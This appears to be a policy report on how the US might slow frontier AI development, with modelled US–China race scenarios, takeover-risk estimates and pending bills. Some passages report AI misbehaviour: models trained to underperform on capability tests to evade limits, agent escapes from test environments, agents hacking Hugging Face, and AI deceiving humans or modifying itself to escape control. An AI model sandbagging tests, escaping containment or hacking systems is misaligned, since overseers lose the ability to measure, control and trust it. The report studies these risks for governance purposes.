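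Companies can also improve a model after its main training run, known as pretraining. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that lawmakers had built their rules around pretraining just as companies were turning to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. He doubted that the AI Act's threshold would cover gains made after pretraining unless regulators stretched its wording. Fine-tuning a model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain it, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). In an illustration from *Beyond Training*, a developer reaches the same capability with a hundredth of the training compute by letting the model reason for longer or try many answers.

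In-house use is the most serious gap that a law about superintelligence could leave. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but Barnett notes that a few can run it. A company with a model that can do AI research can find better algorithms by running the model. Neither a limit on training nor a rule that applied only at release would stop this.

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, still wants limits on training, because training is much easier to control than inference. But he thinks governments would also have to restrict research if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. One approach is to track the fairly small number of leading researchers and interview them about their work, though this would achieve much less once AI systems did the research.

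### How much does less compute slow progress?

In an earlier study, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute the original researchers needed to develop each of 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nine took a negligible number of operations. Limiting researchers to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of the improvements. He concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

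The study counts only experiments that researchers published, so it misses failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. It also leaves out closed models. These gaps make it understate how much compute progress takes. But researchers with fewer chips would probably have used them more carefully. Excluding improvements that needed almost no compute, the amount used to develop each one was growing by a factor of about two and a half a year. If that trend continued, a typical improvement in 2028 would need about a thousand H100s, so limits on compute would have more effect then.

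*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) found a much stronger effect. METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute had grown exponentially for years. In the paper's model, compute for experiments limits how fast algorithms improve, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. OpenAI's own forecast has its spending growth slowing from about 2028. Under that forecast, the paper projects that AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than it would without the slowdown.

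They tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share algorithms but differ in compute. Time horizons rose with compute roughly as the model predicts, though they do not consider this decisive. Their forecast also assumes that AI researchers will not drive a rapid acceleration. The result is therefore most useful for the years before the Automated Coder and least useful for takeoff.

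During takeoff, much depends on whether more AI researchers can make up for fewer experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this with two models, using data on AI companies. Research labour readily replaces compute in the first model but hardly at all in the second, which allows for the growing size of frontier experiments.

A law could work in either case if it limited all the compute a company uses for research, including in-house inference. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so this limit would reduce both the experiments and the number of these systems. A limit on training runs alone would leave the company free to run as many of them as its chips allowed.

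### Rival designs

The Institute for Progress proposes setting the conditions for a slowdown in advance and acting only if companies meet them. *Should we pace AI self improvement*, a guest post by Fist and Khan on the blog Noahpinion, would have the government define which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move chips and staff from that research to spreading existing AI through the economy or making further automation safer.

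Fist and Khan's proposal resembles AI Futures' minimum shares, except that it would start later and rely on incentives. They argue that it need not slow innovation overall, because the same people and chips could speed up other fields. But they don't propose a threshold or an amount of compute to move, so it is impossible to say how long a delay it would cause.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose measures for now that would be worthwhile even if automated research proved harmless. They want Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of this research and to report incidents. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would write guidelines on risk thresholds and human oversight. They are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, and most of their proposals would not slow anyone down by themselves.

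Limits on data centres would restrict the supply of compute instead of its use. Fist and Khan criticise a recent proposal to ban AI data centres because it would keep new compute from useful work as well as from risky research. They are right that useful work would suffer, but stopping the growth of compute would also cause a different kind of delay. In Gan's scenario, a complete freeze from the start of takeoff moves the end of takeoff from month 18 to month 32. The upper half of the capability range then takes seven and a half months, compared with less than four under the 70/25 rule.

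A law that capped the amount of compute for capability research, instead of the share, could get the same delay without stopping construction. In Gan's equations, only that amount affects the speed of research, so all the new chips could go to customers or safety. AI Futures lists absolute limits among the possible designs but does not recommend one. Auditors would do the same work as under the 70/25 rule, and companies would have more incentive to cheat as their total compute grew.

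Under a licensing system, a company would need the government's permission before training or using a model above some level. The regulator would still have to decide what to measure. A licence based on training size would have the gaps described above, and one based on danger would need the same assessors as a risk ceiling. Licensing would also give officials wide discretion. Fist and colleagues want to avoid any new regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies, and licensing carries that risk if only the largest companies can afford to apply.

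### What to prepare, and when to start

AI Futures wants the government and companies to try out all four of its options now. Its priority is a safety share of 5–20%, because nobody has yet worked out exactly what companies would have to publish. The government could also choose and vet auditors in advance and agree with companies on what the auditors may see. AI Futures thinks auditors inside the companies and ordinary law enforcement should be enough for a purely American rule. Agreements between rival states would need more robust technology.

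Regulators also need a way to tell whether a rule is working. AI Futures suggests measuring each company's best internal models on something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some secret tests, and adjusting the shares of compute accordingly. A company might try to avoid tighter limits by training its models to do badly on these tests. Auditors could check for this by training the models further on similar tasks, to see whether hidden abilities emerge, and by using AI to search the company's research records for signs of cheating.

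All this takes staff, so Fist and colleagues want Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and want CAISI to place some of its people inside the companies. They also support stronger legal protection for whistleblowers. Employees are well placed to notice if a company moves its research to chips it has reported as serving customers, but they may stay silent if speaking up could end their careers.

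An early slowdown mostly postpones the Automated Coder and does less to lengthen takeoff, which is the case for waiting until that milestone. Starting now has the advantage, among others, of setting a precedent that makes it easier to slow companies down later. Waiting also requires good timing. Gan examined a case in which safety research becomes more productive as models improve, older safety knowledge loses value, and the risk ceiling is about three times as high as in his main scenario. A year-long pause kept risk below the ceiling only if it began between months 13.5 and 15.8 of takeoff. If it began earlier, the company learned too little about safety, and if it began later, risk had already exceeded the ceiling. Officials with auditors in place and the power to tighten an existing rule might act within those ten weeks, but Congress would be unlikely to pass a new law in that time.

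## How long could the United States hold back, and would that lower the danger?

AI Futures estimates that an American law could buy "at most a year or so" if China did not regulate its own companies. It puts the raw American lead at about four to eight months. But much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, so AI Futures thinks China would need roughly a year to catch up if American companies stopped. It does not show how it calculated the one-year estimate from the four-to-eight-month lead.

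AI Futures thinks a one-year slowdown is worth having even without a treaty. China might decide to slow down too, because it also wants AI development to be safe. Even if it didn't, American officials would gain experience they could use later in an international system. Slowing down could even leave the United States further ahead, if companies used the time to protect their models from theft. If China came close to overtaking the United States, the government could let American companies speed up again. This option makes a slowdown less risky for the United States, but it also means the slowdown could last only as long as the American lead.

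AI Futures illustrates the benefit with the same hypothetical fall in takeover risk, from 75% to about 40%, that it used to derive its risk ceiling. The 40% figure therefore applies to a well-run system of risk assessments, not a halt. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) gave a similar range, from 75% with almost no safety effort to 7% with ten years of work and strong international cooperation. He later co-wrote *AI 2040* with AI Futures staff, so his numbers are not an independent check on theirs.

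### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

A six-month lead does not mean that China would catch up six months after a halt. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) explains why with a model in which China makes progress in two ways. Its own research moves it forward at a steady speed, *a*. Diffusion, which is everything it gains from American work by reading, copying, distilling or stealing, closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap each month. As the gap narrows, there is less left to copy, so China's progress slows.

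Suppose the gap is *G* on the day American companies stop. Each month it shrinks by *a*, plus δ times whatever is left of it, so after *t* months the remaining gap is:

gap = (*G* + *a*/δ) × e^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ

China catches up when the gap reaches zero, which happens when e^(−δ*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + δ*G*/*a*). Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time, *T*\*:

*T*\* = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ δ, where *u* = δ*G* ÷ *a*

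Here *u* is the ratio of China's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research on the day of the halt. If *u* is 3, diffusion was contributing three times as much.

For example, the gap might be six months and *u* might be 3.9. Before the halt, China was keeping pace with the United States, so its own research and diffusion together advanced it one month's progress each month. Its own research supplied 1 ÷ 4.9 of that, or about 0.20, and diffusion supplied the other 0.80. So δ is 0.80 ÷ 6, or about 0.133, and the catch-up time is ln(4.9) ÷ 0.133, or about 12 months. China closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

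If China had kept pace through its own research alone, it would not slow down after the halt and would catch up in six months. The extra six months in the example come entirely from China's dependence on American work.

Gan chose the value of *u* that turns a six-month lead into AI Futures' one-year estimate rather than measuring it, which implies that China gets 80% of its progress from diffusion. To give the same year, diffusion would have to supply 94% if the lead were four months and 58% if it were eight. The formula therefore cannot confirm the estimate, but it does show how much of China's progress would have to come from diffusion, for a given lead, if the estimate is right.

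That belief looks a little too strong. Gan's full simulation starts at the Automated Coder and lets compute grow and AI speed up research. In it, China's own research runs at only 13% of the speed that American companies would reach with equally good models. By the square-root rule from the previous section, a country would need only 1.7% of American research compute to reach that speed. The Institute for Progress estimates a 16-fold gap in compute, which would give China about 6% of American compute and a quarter of American research speed. In the closest case that Gan reports, where China's research runs at 27% of American speed, China catches up in 9.1 months.

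### Slowing down instead of stopping

A country that slows down can hold back for longer than one that stops. If American companies keep moving at a speed *v*, the gap grows by *v* each month, while China's own research shrinks it by *a* and diffusion closes a fraction δ of it. The gap settles at (*v* − *a*) ÷ δ, where these effects balance. As long as *v* is at least as large as *a*, China never overtakes the United States, because it has less to copy as it catches up and its own research is no faster than American progress.

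In Gan's simulation, this means that American companies can go very slowly. They only have to match China's own research, which takes about 1.7% of the compute they normally use for capability research. That research normally uses half their compute, so they need about 0.86% of the total. A share of 0.85% is just enough, because China draws level just as the United States completes its takeoff. At 0.5%, China overtakes after about 20 months, even with a quarter of American compute going to safety research.

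At 0.85%, takeoff ends in month 46.9 instead of month 18, so superintelligence arrives almost 29 months later. This delay is much longer than AI Futures' estimate of one year, but AI Futures estimated how long American companies could stand still before China caught up. Catching up at the start of takeoff does not give China superintelligence, and if China depends on American progress, it slows down when American progress does.

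Even a permanent American halt would produce a long delay on these assumptions. China would reach the Automated Coder in month 12 and would then have to get through takeoff alone. The calculation of a temporary halt in the previous section put a full-speed American takeoff at 1.83 units of research capacity. At 13% of American speed, China would need about 14 units, so it would finish in month *t*, where:

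2^(*t*/12) = 2 + 14

This gives *t* = 48. China would build the first superintelligence, two and a half years late. A halt that ended early enough would keep China from finishing first. Gan finds that if the United States stopped for three years, China would pass it during the halt, but American companies would restart with so many new chips that they would still finish first, in month 39.6.

mtslive says an American slowdown can slow everyone. That would be true in Gan's simulation, because Gan assumes that China does little of its own research. mtslive wanted someone to measure how much of each foreign model's ability depends on public American models. Nobody has a good figure for this dependence, which affects the length of the delay more than the size of the lead does.

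### What the delay does to the danger

A longer delay does not necessarily make catastrophe less likely. In Gan's simulation, existing models could cause a catastrophe in any month, and the chance is higher for more capable models. Training a stronger model adds a risk that depends on how much capability rises, not on how long the rise takes. Going slowly therefore leaves the training risk unchanged and adds months of exposure to dangerous models. It lowers the total risk only if safety research in those extra months reduces the danger by more than the longer exposure adds.

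In his companion paper, Gan calculated how a year's delay would affect a single country if safety research achieved nothing. The delay would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if it came from minimum shares for customers and safety, and by 16.8 points if it came from a rule limiting AI research to older models.

In the simulation with a rival, safety research does work, but Chinese safety research is half as productive as American. A full-speed American takeoff carries a 75% risk by itself. With China racing six months behind, the worldwide risk is 80%, of which 67 points come from American AI and 13 from Chinese AI. Spending only 0.85% of American compute on capability research cuts the American part to 13 points, but the Chinese part rises to 59 because Chinese companies spend years close to the frontier without slowing down. The delay of almost 29 months therefore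 lowers the worldwide risk by eight points, to 72%.

Other measures do much better or much worse. The table gives Gan's figure for worldwide risk under each one and the delays that follow from his equations. The delays for the pause that serves only customers and for the last two rules are based on the settings in his companion paper. The final column shows the results without an assumption about what happens after the first country finishes.

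| American measure, while China races | Delay (months) | Worldwide risk | Points from Chinese AI | Risk if both takeoffs run to the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 80% | 13 | 99% |
| 12-month pause, research compute moved to safety | 5 | 29% | 10 | 94% |
| 5% capability research, 25% safety | 15 | 41% | 31 | 86% |
| 25% safety, taken from customers | 0 | 57% | 16 | 99% |
| 2.5% capability research, usual safety | 20 | 57% | 33 | 83% |
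| 0.85% capability research, 25% safety | 29 | 67% | 64 | 67% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 8 | 71% | 18 | 96% |
| 0.85% capability research, usual safety | 29 | 72% | 59 | 72% |
| AI research only with older models | up to 12 | 87% | 36 | 97% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | up to 12 | 97% | 47 | 99% |

The year-long pause with safety research gives the lowest risk, 29%, although it delays superintelligence by only five months. When safety research gets its usual 5% of compute, a month of it removes 8.3% of the danger from every later model. During the pause, companies also give safety research the half of their compute that normally goes to capability research, and safety knowledge grows a little over twice as fast. After a year, later American models are 89% less dangerous than they would have been without the pause. The companies then use the chips that arrived during the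 pause to get through the rest of takeoff quickly, so they spend less time with each dangerous model.

If the companies serve customers during the pause instead, which is AI Futures' simplest option, the risk is 71% and China overtakes, although this pause probably also starts later, in month 10. Raising safety research from 5% to 25% of compute by taking compute from customers lowers the risk to 57% without slowing anyone. Cutting capability research to 2.5% gives the same risk but takes 20 extra months. On these numbers, a law meant to reduce danger should prioritize increasing safety research over delaying superintelligence.

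### Why slowing down late backfires

In Gan's simulation, two of AI Futures' four options raise the worldwide risk above the 80% expected with no law. A risk ceiling raises it to 97%, and a rule that limits AI research to older models raises it to 87%. But if China did not exist, the ceiling would lower the risk from 75% to 65%, and the older-models rule would lower it to 68%.

Both rules let American companies go fast early in takeoff and hold them back near the end, when the models are very capable and China can gain a lot from them. China keeps going at full speed while American companies slow down, so it catches up. The world then has two extremely dangerous programmes at the same time, and Chinese safety research has achieved less. Measures that fix low shares of compute do less harm because they spread the delay over the whole takeoff.

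The older-models rule that Gan tested is probably much stricter than the one AI Futures proposed, with a lag of 21 months instead of nine. A nine-month lag would slow American companies less, so it should also give China less chance to catch up. Gan's ceiling is closer to the one AI Futures suggested.

AI Futures, by contrast, wants the slowdown to come late, when smarter AI can help with safety research. The disagreement comes down to how quickly safety research improves. The companion paper, which has no rival in it, puts the value of one month's pause at:

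value = *m* × *A* − *w*

*A* is the total danger still to come, *m* is the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and *w* is the danger of spending another month with the current model. Danger is measured as cumulative hazard, so an *A* of 1.386 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the start of takeoff, with the usual amount of safety research, the value of pausing for a month, *mA* − *w*, is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The value then falls and turns negative in month 15.9, because by then the current model is dangerous and little of takeoff remains to be made safer.

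This calculation holds *m* constant, which AI Futures would not accept. Gan therefore tried a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff and half of the early knowledge is useless for the final models. The best time to begin a year's pause then moves from the first day to month 9.2. This later pause lowers the risk by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate one, so waiting gains only about three points even under assumptions that favour it. Waiting longer might be justified if safety research became far more than three times as productive, as it would if superhuman AI could do years of human safety work in a week.

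Gan also tested ten versions of how safety research might work, again without a rival. A pause with safety research lowered the risk by 21 to 68 points. The ceiling's effect ranged from lowering the risk by 74 points to raising it by 24. The ceiling did best when safety research improved with capability or when danger continued after takeoff. Lawmakers will not know which version is right when they draft the law, and this uncertainty favours an early pause over a ceiling even without considering China.

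### Making the lead last longer

The United States could also try to slow China. Gan estimates that halving diffusion would increase the time China needs to catch up from 12 months to about 15. A 12-month pause would then carry a worldwide risk of 25% instead of 29%, because China would be further from the most dangerous capabilities. Using the extra months to extend the pause would lower the risk to 18%.

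In the earlier example, China caught up sooner without diffusion because it was stronger at research, and had stayed six months behind without any help. Here, China is as weak at research as before and also has less to copy, so it takes longer to catch up. If it lost every kind of diffusion on the day of the halt, by Gan's equations it would catch up in about 20 months.

Restricting China's chips slows its own research. If that research were a quarter slower, China would take 13.5 months to catch up, and a longer pause could lower the risk to 24%. A 10% cut in either diffusion or Chinese research adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time.

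Halving diffusion would be hard, because defences against distillation would not stop diffusion through the other channels. Gan does not model the cost or feasibility of any of this. A pause might itself reduce diffusion a little if companies published less during it, though AI Futures proposes that they publish more of their safety research.

### How far to trust these numbers

All the risks discussed so far rest on the assumption that the first country to complete takeoff also ends the danger from the other country's AI. Gan suggests it might do this through some defensive intervention. In practice, an American company would have to use its superintelligence, or let the government use it, to stop the Chinese programme or make it harmless. A law meant to prevent recklessness would therefore end up depending on a very drastic act.

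If this does not happen and China completes its own takeoff, the ranking changes. The year-long pause leaves a risk of 94%, hardly better than the 99% of an unrestricted race. The risk is lowest when American companies go as slowly as they can while keeping the lead, at 67% with extra safety research and 72% without. Since China's takeoff will happen at some point in this case, the most important thing is that it happens late, after Chinese companies have had longer to learn about safety. With the pause, American companies finish in month 23, and China then has a finished American system to learn from.

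Sharing safety research is very valuable in this case. If Chinese safety research were as productive as American research, the pause would leave 62% instead of 94%. If Chinese companies stayed half as productive as American companies but adopted half of what those companies learned, the pause would leave 47%. This strongly supports AI Futures' proposal to make companies publish their safety work, which Congress could require without slowing anyone down.

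Gan took the six-month lead, the year to catch up, the eighteen-month takeoff and the 75% risk from AI Futures' post, so his results are not independent support for it. He also set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause, with compute held constant, would lower a 75% risk to 40%. The simulation was therefore bound to show that a pause with safety research helps a great deal. It does add a comparison between measures and the finding that some of them backfire when a rival is racing.

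The 75% is high compared with the estimates Gan cites. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers had median answers of 5–10%. Gan finds that if a full-speed American takeoff carried a 25% risk, a race with China would carry 28%. Scaling his other results in the same way gives about 7% for the pause with safety research and 23% for the slowest pace. The ranking stays the same, but each month of delay lowers the risk by less, and people who expect large benefits from AI would have more reason to object.

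A slower takeoff makes the pause less useful. If takeoff lasted 36 months at full speed, the best pause would start in month 14.8 and leave a 49% risk, compared with 87% for a race. American companies could still pause for only about 12 months before China overtook them.

The simulation also keeps China's path fixed. China does not buy more chips when it sees an opening, or slow down in response to an American slowdown. Either response could change the results more than the choice between two American rules, and Gan lists the fixed path as a limitation of his work.

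The Institute for Progress comes closest to an independent estimate, putting the lead at about 13 months without distillation. Dario Amodei, whom Gan also cites, thinks slowing capability gains could allow a year or two for safety work. Together with the nine-month estimate, which assumes China has stronger research of its own, these figures suggest that an American halt could last between nine months and a little over a year before China caught up. The estimates agree partly because they all extend past trends, and none allows for a Chinese crash programme.

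### What a delay of several years would take

The simulation suggests how large an advantage in compute the United States would need. Let *R* be the number of times more compute that American companies normally spend on capability research than Chinese ones do, and assume that both countries use it equally well. The slowest American takeoff that keeps the lead then ends in month *t*, where:

2^(*t*/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √*R*

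A 16-fold advantage gives *t* ≈ 37, a delay of about 19 months. A two-year delay requires about a 32-fold advantage, and a three-year delay requires about a 140-fold advantage. If the Institute for Progress's projected ratios for new chips in 2026 held for all compute, the delay could be about 24 months without smuggling and 15 months with it. If Nvidia could sell its best chips directly to China, the delay would shrink to four months. The length of the delay would therefore depend as much on export controls as on the law that slowed American companies.

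These delays assume that the slowdown begins at the Automated Coder and that American companies let their whole lead disappear by the end. Starting earlier could add months at lower levels of capability. In the 29-month case, the United States would have no time left to react to a Chinese surprise in the final months, so a cautious government would choose a much shorter delay.

*R* would also have to stay high for the whole period, which depends on what companies and governments do. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, an undated checklist, includes the question of whether an American company could move abroad to escape the rules. A commenter suggests Canada and Mexico as places for large data centres, though Canada might well copy American law if Washington pressed it to. If a leading company moved its researchers and most of its chips, the new host country would start with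 much of the American lead, and the calculation for China would no longer apply.

The United States might reverse its rules once it saw its lead disappearing. AI Futures treats that possibility as a safeguard, but the long delays in Gan's simulation depend on the rules staying in place. At 0.85%, Congress would have to keep American capability research below a fiftieth of its normal share of compute for nearly four years, while Chinese companies came steadily closer.

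Holding back would be easier for the United States if China also slowed down without a treaty. AI Futures thinks China might, but the checklist's author thinks it very unlikely. The author's overall guess is that the government should avoid slowing the leading companies much and focus on slowing foreign progress, for example by restricting exports and the publication of research. Evidence that foreign companies are further behind than they appear, or that American ones are less safe, would change the author's mind. The escapes from test environments in July and September are evidence about the safety of American companies, but there is no comparable record for Chinese ones.

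## What have American lawmakers proposed and passed?

No American law limits how fast companies may develop AI, and none of the main bills in Congress adopts any of AI Futures' four pacing options as written. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to a halt. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

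### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have published two definitions of superintelligence. An early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI that can "match or exceed" humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release of 23 September, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, narrows this to AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Both also include any AI capable of disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

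The House bill uses the later, narrower definition. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it covers AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The early wording might have banned models already on sale, since a model that writes code, translates and answers legal questions as well as most people arguably matches humans across a broad range of tasks. The later wording probably doesn't cover those models, since OpenAI's agents still often need human help with research tasks that take several hours.

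The sponsors' wording leaves open whether "human" means a typical person or an expert. If courts took it to mean a typical person, the ban would apply well before AI could outperform the best humans at virtually everything.

Current models are more likely to be affected by another part of the bill, which bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines this as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. These include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and an AI modifying its own functions.

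Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of these characteristics. Deployment includes internal use, so a company could not avoid the ban by keeping such a system in-house.

### Would current models be illegal?

On an ordinary reading, the bill would cover today's most capable AI systems. In their press release, the sponsors claim that today's AI can get round restrictions to hack into computers and can "automate research to build smarter AI". Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects to the bill mainly because it would cover existing systems. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled, mostly because of AI, and Reason accepts that it is debatable whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But it points out that the bill does not qualify the word "automate" in the same way.

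A company could reply that automating some research tasks is not the same as automating the process. Anthropic, for example, classifies none of its research as AL5, the level at which no human is involved. But that reply would not address the words "greatly accelerate". It would also be irrelevant to hacking, and OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July.

Under this reading, the bill would do much more than hold AI at its present level. Companies would have to remove the banned abilities from their models or give up the models. Removing the abilities would be difficult, because a model that is good at programming in general is also useful for AI research.

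The sponsors describe a milder bill. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports him saying that it targets recursive self-improvement, which the article explains as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. No company claims to have such a model. But according to Reason, the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. If the sponsors mean only full automation, they need to rewrite the bill's list of characteristics.

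### The pause and what follows it

The bill would also pause "advanced" AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. The Standard reports that an advanced system is generally one trained with at least 10^25 operations, and that the department's secretary would adjust this threshold each year. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. The ban on fine-tuning would close a gap left by rules that cover only pretraining.

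A threshold of 10^25 operations leaves room for a lot of research. On Barnett's trend, a typical algorithmic improvement would need roughly a thousand H100 chips in 2028. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips would take more than nine months to perform 10^25 operations. Companies could therefore keep testing ideas on smaller models, with help from models they had already released, unless the ban on precursor characteristics applied to those models. AI Futures' version of a halt is stricter because it allows companies to run models only for outside customers.

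The secretary would also have to keep lowering the threshold. On the low estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, so the threshold would have to fall by two-thirds a year to keep covering the same capabilities.

The pause has no fixed end date. If it began with takeoff and the department took two years to get ready, the earlier formula for a temporary halt gives a delay of about twelve and a half months, compared with five months for a one-year pause. A president who disliked the law could shorten the pause by hiring quickly and issuing weak rules, and one who wanted a longer pause could leave posts empty.

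After the pause, companies would need permission to continue. Roll Call reports that they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a dangerous system modified, disabled or taken off the internet. How much this licensing system slowed companies would depend on the department's rules. None of these accounts mentions a limit on research compute or a numerical ceiling on risk.

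### Penalties and the search for an agreement

People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Recklessness generally means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so prosecutors would not have to prove that an engineer intended to build a banned system. This could make companies very cautious, because nobody can fully predict what a large training run will produce.

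Under the sponsors' proposed "corporate death penalty", a company would have to dissolve, give up its charter and stop doing business for good, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Tom's Guide reports that companies could also forfeit intellectual property and other assets. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. AI Futures suggests that penalties this severe might let the government rely on interviews and whistleblowers instead of a large staff of inspectors.

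The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department. The bill would start a mandatory domestic pause even without an international agreement, although Casar said that some people, including some in the tech industry, had objected to this.

If no international agreement followed the permanent ban, other countries would determine when superintelligence is built. In Gan's simulation, China would then build it first, two and a half years later than it would have been built without the ban. The export controls could lengthen that delay by slowing China's research.

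### A shorter bill on automated research

Casar has since suggested a narrower bill. In early November, the day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. Reason reports that he then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on this subject should be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican support. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

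The main choice left for Congress is whether to ban AI systems that can automate AI research or only the use of AI for that research. The existing bill would ban the systems, whatever their owners do with them. A coding model that a hospital uses to maintain its software would be illegal if it could also speed up AI research enough. AI Futures' rule on older models bans the use instead. Under that approach, the hospital could keep its coding model, but auditors would have to monitor what AI companies did with it.

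If a ban applied only when no human took part, a company could easily evade it by keeping one employee to approve each step. Casar would need to limit partial automation, which is hard to measure without relying on the companies' own ratings.

Others want Congress to organise itself before it settles on a rule. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, calls for a committee of both houses on the danger of automated AI research.

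### Stopping data centres

Sanders had already tried to limit the supply of compute. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, which is dated 25 March. The findings in *Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill, include warnings from Elon Musk and Dario Amodei about AI's effects on jobs and humanity.

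The bill would stop the "construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects", according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The moratorium would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ended it. The bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections, making it harder for companies to build the same data centres abroad.

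The quoted clause is unclear on whether a company could put newer chips into an existing data centre. If it could, its compute would keep growing, though more slowly.

Even a complete freeze on compute would leave companies free to choose how they used it. Gan's scenario, in which a freeze pushes the end of takeoff to month 32, assumes that companies keep using half their compute for capability research and 45% for customers. If a company moved all the customers' compute to research, its research compute would rise by a factor of 1.9. By the square-root rule, research would then run 1.38 times as fast:

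32 ÷ 1.38 ≈ 23

The delay would shrink from fourteen months to five if companies dropped all their customers. Few could afford to do that, so the real delay would probably fall between those figures. Even so, a moratorium on construction would work better together with a limit on research compute. The bill has no such limit and does not directly cover in-house models or automated research.

### Bills that would test models

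Most of the other federal bills concern the danger of particular models, and several would have the government test them. The oldest, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, is U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and hand over material such as code, training data and model weights, according to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

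According to CongressDocket, a site that summarises legislation, this bill defines superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods, perform at a superhuman level across domains and potentially modify itself to escape human control. This is closer to the usual meaning than the Sanders and Casar definition because it requires several abilities together. But the bill would have the government study such systems, not ban them.

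S. 2938 also defines "deploy" as giving someone outside the developer's custody access to a system. A rule tied to deployment would therefore not cover in-house use, although the testing programme might still examine the model. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the programme would have to produce a plan that includes continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud computing. That monitoring could later help enforce a limit on compute. The Senate had not debated the bill on the floor by June 2026. A draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, contains an Energy Department programme with the same name as the one in S. 2938, according to a summary from her office.

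The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft, relies more on outside verifiers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, its part on frontier AI provides for independent verification organisations and defines terms such as catastrophic risk, large frontier developer and critical safety incident. The listed terms don't include internal deployment or automated research. A verifier could tell the government whether a company managed its risks acceptably, but a company that passed could develop AI at any speed.

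Lawmakers had made three stronger proposals by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a draft SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

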